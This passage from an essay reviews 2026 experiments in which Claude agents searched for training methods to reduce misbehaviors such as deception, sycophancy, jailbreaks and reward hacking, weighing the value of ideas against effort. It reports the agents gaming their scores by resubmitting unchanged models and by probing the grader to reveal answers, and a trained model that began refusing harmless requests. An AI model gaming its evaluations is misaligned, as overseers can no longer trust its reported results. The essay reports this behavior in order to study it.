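5. Test the raters on cases with the best available answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a useful model for this step. Its researchers wanted to know how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points, and used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs. They first checked it on 164 pairs, where it recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 different ones, and then corrected the shares for these errors.
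6. Calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole programs at random from the set, not single advances, and repeat the analysis with other plausible error rates. The study of AI reviewers drew whole papers in this way 10,000 times. With only five programs, even this will give a rough answer, so the team should also show what happens when it leaves out each program in turn.
7. Decide what result would change a decision. If a funder would hire the same people whether the share was 40% or 89%, ten more cases are not worth the cost of classifying them.

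## What do experiments with automated alignment researchers show about ideas and effort?

Nobody can rerun 2023 without DPO to see what would have happened. With AI agents, researchers can get closer to that test by repeating a problem many times and varying only the ideas, as the speedrunning benchmark did with its hints, or only the number of attempts. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on alignment problems.

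### Five agents and ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program in August. It covered ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small open model.

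Four other agents first surveyed the published methods and wrote instructions for reproducing them. The five researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. In each round, a researcher read the survey and the other researchers' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The researchers weren't allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. They also had to describe each method and their reasons for it before seeing any of its results, so that hindsight couldn't affect what they recorded.

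The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a model's score on a safety test from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares and takes the nth root. Shares of 50%, 50% and 4% therefore combine to 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%. A method that fails to improve the model's score on even one test gets zero overall.

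The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen. The gains held for models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents had not just tuned their methods to the tests.

However, the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but according to their appendix, this check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

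In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, it was directly optimizing for the audit score, while Anthropic's training presumably had other goals as well.

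### Agents against people

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the problems.

| Problem | Human ideas | Gap closed by best agent method | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
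|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 96% | 0.0 |

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.9 hours for that average, which is wide because there were only seven problems. At their figure of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips. A human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

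The people were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test anything. They submitted a written proposal, which Chen and colleagues carried out, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size could hardly explain the result for jailbreaks, where the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the best agent method closed 67%. But it would account for more than half of the agents' lead on sycophancy, where the best human idea closed 12% and the best agent method closed 26%. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an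 agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would raise its score.

The comparison also can't separate ideas from effort, because it sets one untested idea against 150 tested ones. The deception results suggest that testing accounted for much of the difference. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. A person had found the main idea within eight hours, and might have found similar refinements after a few rounds of testing.

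### Starting from a human idea

A better test keeps the effort the same and changes the idea. Chen and colleagues ran 30 new searches that each started from one of the human ideas. The agents first had to carry out that idea faithfully, but could then improve it, combine it with others or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In 30 matching searches, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

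Chen and colleagues warn that comparing their two groups of agents "does not test whether human ideas help", because both groups read the same literature, which is full of human ideas. The results therefore don't show that effort alone is enough. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that Jerry Wei and colleagues had published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. DPO was the clearest case of an idea-driven advance among the three alignment histories, and the agents did not have to invent it.

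The experiment therefore measures what one more human idea adds for agents that already have a whole field's published ideas. The result matters to a funder deciding whether to pay experts to suggest starting points for such agents. It is almost no evidence of how well the agents would have done without the published ideas.

The experiment has limits even as a test of one more idea. Ten of the 30 human ideas were for problems on which no human idea had scored above zero, so a third of the guided searches began from something that hadn't worked. Power seeking had only one pair of searches, and no problem had more than seven, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. A brilliant idea might have helped a great deal, but the 30 may not have included one.

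### Variety and novelty

In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues tested whether a team gains more from several human ideas than from one. They ran three kinds of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents had a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

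Different starting ideas made the search broader, but only briefly. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety in bits, with 3 bits meaning that all eight families were equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all the teams had fallen to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The agents could see each other's scores, so they probably copied whatever was working.

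Chen and colleagues also had three Claude models rate how surprising each idea was, from 1 to 100. The human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33 and the agents' winning methods 36. By Claude's ratings, the human ideas were somewhat more original, but they were less successful.

In two further searches, agents could test an idea only if a judge rated it above 60 for surprise. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% in the ordinary search. On power seeking, both searches reached 41%. In the safety audits, however, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Prime Intellect's novelty rule in the speedrun did worse, as no idea under it improved on the starting point. With one search per problem, we can't tell whether novelty helped or one search was lucky.

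### Taking a method away

The strongest evidence that ideas matter comes from a smaller experiment in the appendix, in which Chen and colleagues restricted the methods agents could use against sycophancy.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Training on example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Training on example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Training on example answers plus self-distillation, with any permitted data | 18.7% |
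| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model to match the answer probabilities it produces in a better situation, such as when no user is pressing it to agree. Adding this one technique quadrupled the result. The agents in the first row tried more methods than any other group but came last, so extra attempts did not make up for the missing technique.

But Chen and colleagues banned the techniques without hiding them, so an agent that thought of self-distillation still couldn't use it. The experiment therefore shows how valuable the technique was, but not how hard it would have been to find. If any competent agent would have thought of it within an hour, the field would have lost very little had it never been published.

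Removing the literature survey came closer to withholding ideas from the agents. Among agents without internet access, those with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy, and those without one closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single search, and repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than these two did, so the difference is weak evidence of a large benefit from published ideas. The agents without a survey had also learned about many of the same methods during training.

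### An earlier study in which directions helped

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that directions from people made a large difference. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

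Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. Each agent had received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools for looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight than others.

A second team of nine agents received no directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A few words of guidance made the same kind of effort much more productive, as one would expect if ideas and effort are complements.

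People did more in this research than propose directions, although Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called that their only meaningful role. They also chose the problem, designed the score, and tried to remove shortcuts from the data. The agents found other shortcuts anyway. One was to change a single answer, resubmit the results, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

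The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Wen's group gave its agents vague directions while Chen's gave detailed proposals. During development, Wen's group had found that detailed ideas written in advance by Claude worked much worse than vague directions, partly because many sounded sensible but failed. Chen's agents also used a newer model and began with a literature survey, which may have already given them enough variety. The difference could also be due to chance, since Wen's group compared only one team of each kind. Chen's later study included more runs, but it doesn't show that vague directions would have been useless.

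Wen's agents were also less successful outside the setting where they scored 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas the agents hadn't worked on. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Both studies come from Anthropic's programs, and Anthropic sells the model that did the research. In the August study, Claude models also checked for cheating, ran the safety audits and judged novelty. The code for both studies is public, so other groups can repeat much of the work.

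### Problems that nobody can score

All of these problems came with a score, and effort may be enough for exactly this kind of problem. If agents can test ideas easily and reliably, they can succeed even if many of their ideas are bad.

Suppose that one proposal in 200 is good. With a perfect test, 150 proposals give a 53% chance of finding a good one, and 1,500 make it almost certain. Now suppose the only test is a reviewer who accepts every good proposal but also one in ten of the bad ones. From 1,500 proposals, the reviewer will accept about 7 good ones and 149 bad ones, so 5% of the accepted proposals are good. With 15,000 proposals, the reviewer will accept more good ones, but the share is still 5%, and nobody can tell which ones they are.

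In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. They argue that much of alignment research is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgment is systematically wrong. They say this second group includes deciding what a test result implies about a more advanced model, combining evidence from studies that share the same assumptions, and choosing which lines of research to pursue.

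Researchers in other sciences have similar problems but usually correct their mistakes over time, as physicists did when they gave up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead a company to release a dangerous one. They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

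Chen and colleagues found that even a problem with a score can be fuzzy if the score is too narrow. They had three teams of eight agents each optimize a single jailbreak test. The teams proposed 1,188 methods. Each team's winning method did well on its own test, but on tests the team hadn't used, the average change was close to zero. In the main study, the agents' effort was useful only because people had chosen several different tests.

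Longer runs on larger models showed the same dependence. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best result scored 48 out of 100, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The best acceptable result scored 22. If nobody had thought to check for unnecessary refusals, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful.

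The paper's title also became more cautious. The earlier title said that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures", while the later one limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a reasonably good record of judging results, so agents that can automate those sciences should be able to automate that part of alignment too. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "taste", the sense of which ideas are promising, and that the bottleneck may move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. It also hopes that better ways of learning from weak teachers could help train agents to judge work whose quality is hard to measure.

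These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. Much useful alignment work can probably be scored, and for that work the experiments are good evidence that more agent labor helps. But if evaluation is the bottleneck, someone still has to think of the right tests, and that may take the kind of rare idea that more attempts don't reliably produce. Agents didn't have to invent the measure of success in either study.

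*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, criticizes the assumption that automated alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

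On this view, neither better ideas nor more agents would help much alone. Chen's experiment can't test this, because the agents started with working tests, available chips and permission to train the models. A defender of automation could reply that the agents made fast, cheap progress once people had provided these things, and that institutions could provide them in advance. That is a fair reply to pessimism about automation, but a defender who makes it accepts the paper's practical point, because the preparation would have to happen before the critical period began.

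### Withholding a key idea

The missing experiment would hide an important idea from the agents while leaving them free to discover it. DPO would be a good choice because its publication date is clear and agents used it heavily against power seeking. Researchers would train a model on data that excludes the DPO paper, later papers that use the method, and software that implements it. They would also remove these from the literature available to the agents and block internet access.

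Three groups of agents, all running this model, would then work on the same problem:

| Group | Extra information | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | None | Shows whether agents find the idea or do well without it |
| Informed | A short description of DPO | Shows what the idea is worth |
| Comparison | An equally long description of another plausible method | Shows whether any suggestion would have helped |

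The informed group shows whether the agents could use DPO at all, so it serves the same purpose as Talkie's modern twin. The comparison group matters because even vague directions helped Wen's agents, so part of the gain might come from receiving any direction at all.

Each group would also need to be tested with several budgets, for example 20, 80, 320 and 1,280 attempts. If informed agents closed 40% of the gap after 20 attempts and uninformed agents needed 320 to do the same, the idea would be equivalent to a 16-fold increase in effort. If the uninformed agents stopped improving at 20%, more effort would not substitute for the idea within the range tested. People who didn't know which group a method came from would decide whether it amounted to DPO.

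The searches would be fairly cheap. At $4 per agent-hour, one search by five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, so 30 searches in each group would cost about $86,000 in total, plus the cost of the chips. Thirty may not be enough, though, because even if none of the 30 uninformed searches found DPO, their true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Training the model would be far more expensive. Using only text from before May 2023 would be the cleanest way to exclude DPO, but, as with other models trained on old text, the model might be too weak to do the research. Filtering DPO out of newer text would leave the model more capable but would probably miss some descriptions of the method. Making an existing model forget DPO would be cheaper, but traces could remain, and the process might damage related knowledge that the agents need. Researchers could look for leaks by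 asking the model about DPO directly and by checking whether it completes the derivation suspiciously easily.

The result would also depend on which other ideas the agents kept. If they could still read about SLiC-HF, the rival method from the same month, removing DPO might make little difference to their results, and the experiment would measure how replaceable DPO was. Removing both methods would measure the value of the whole approach. Researchers should run both versions, because the first approximates a world without DPO's inventors, and the second a world where nobody had thought of anything similar.
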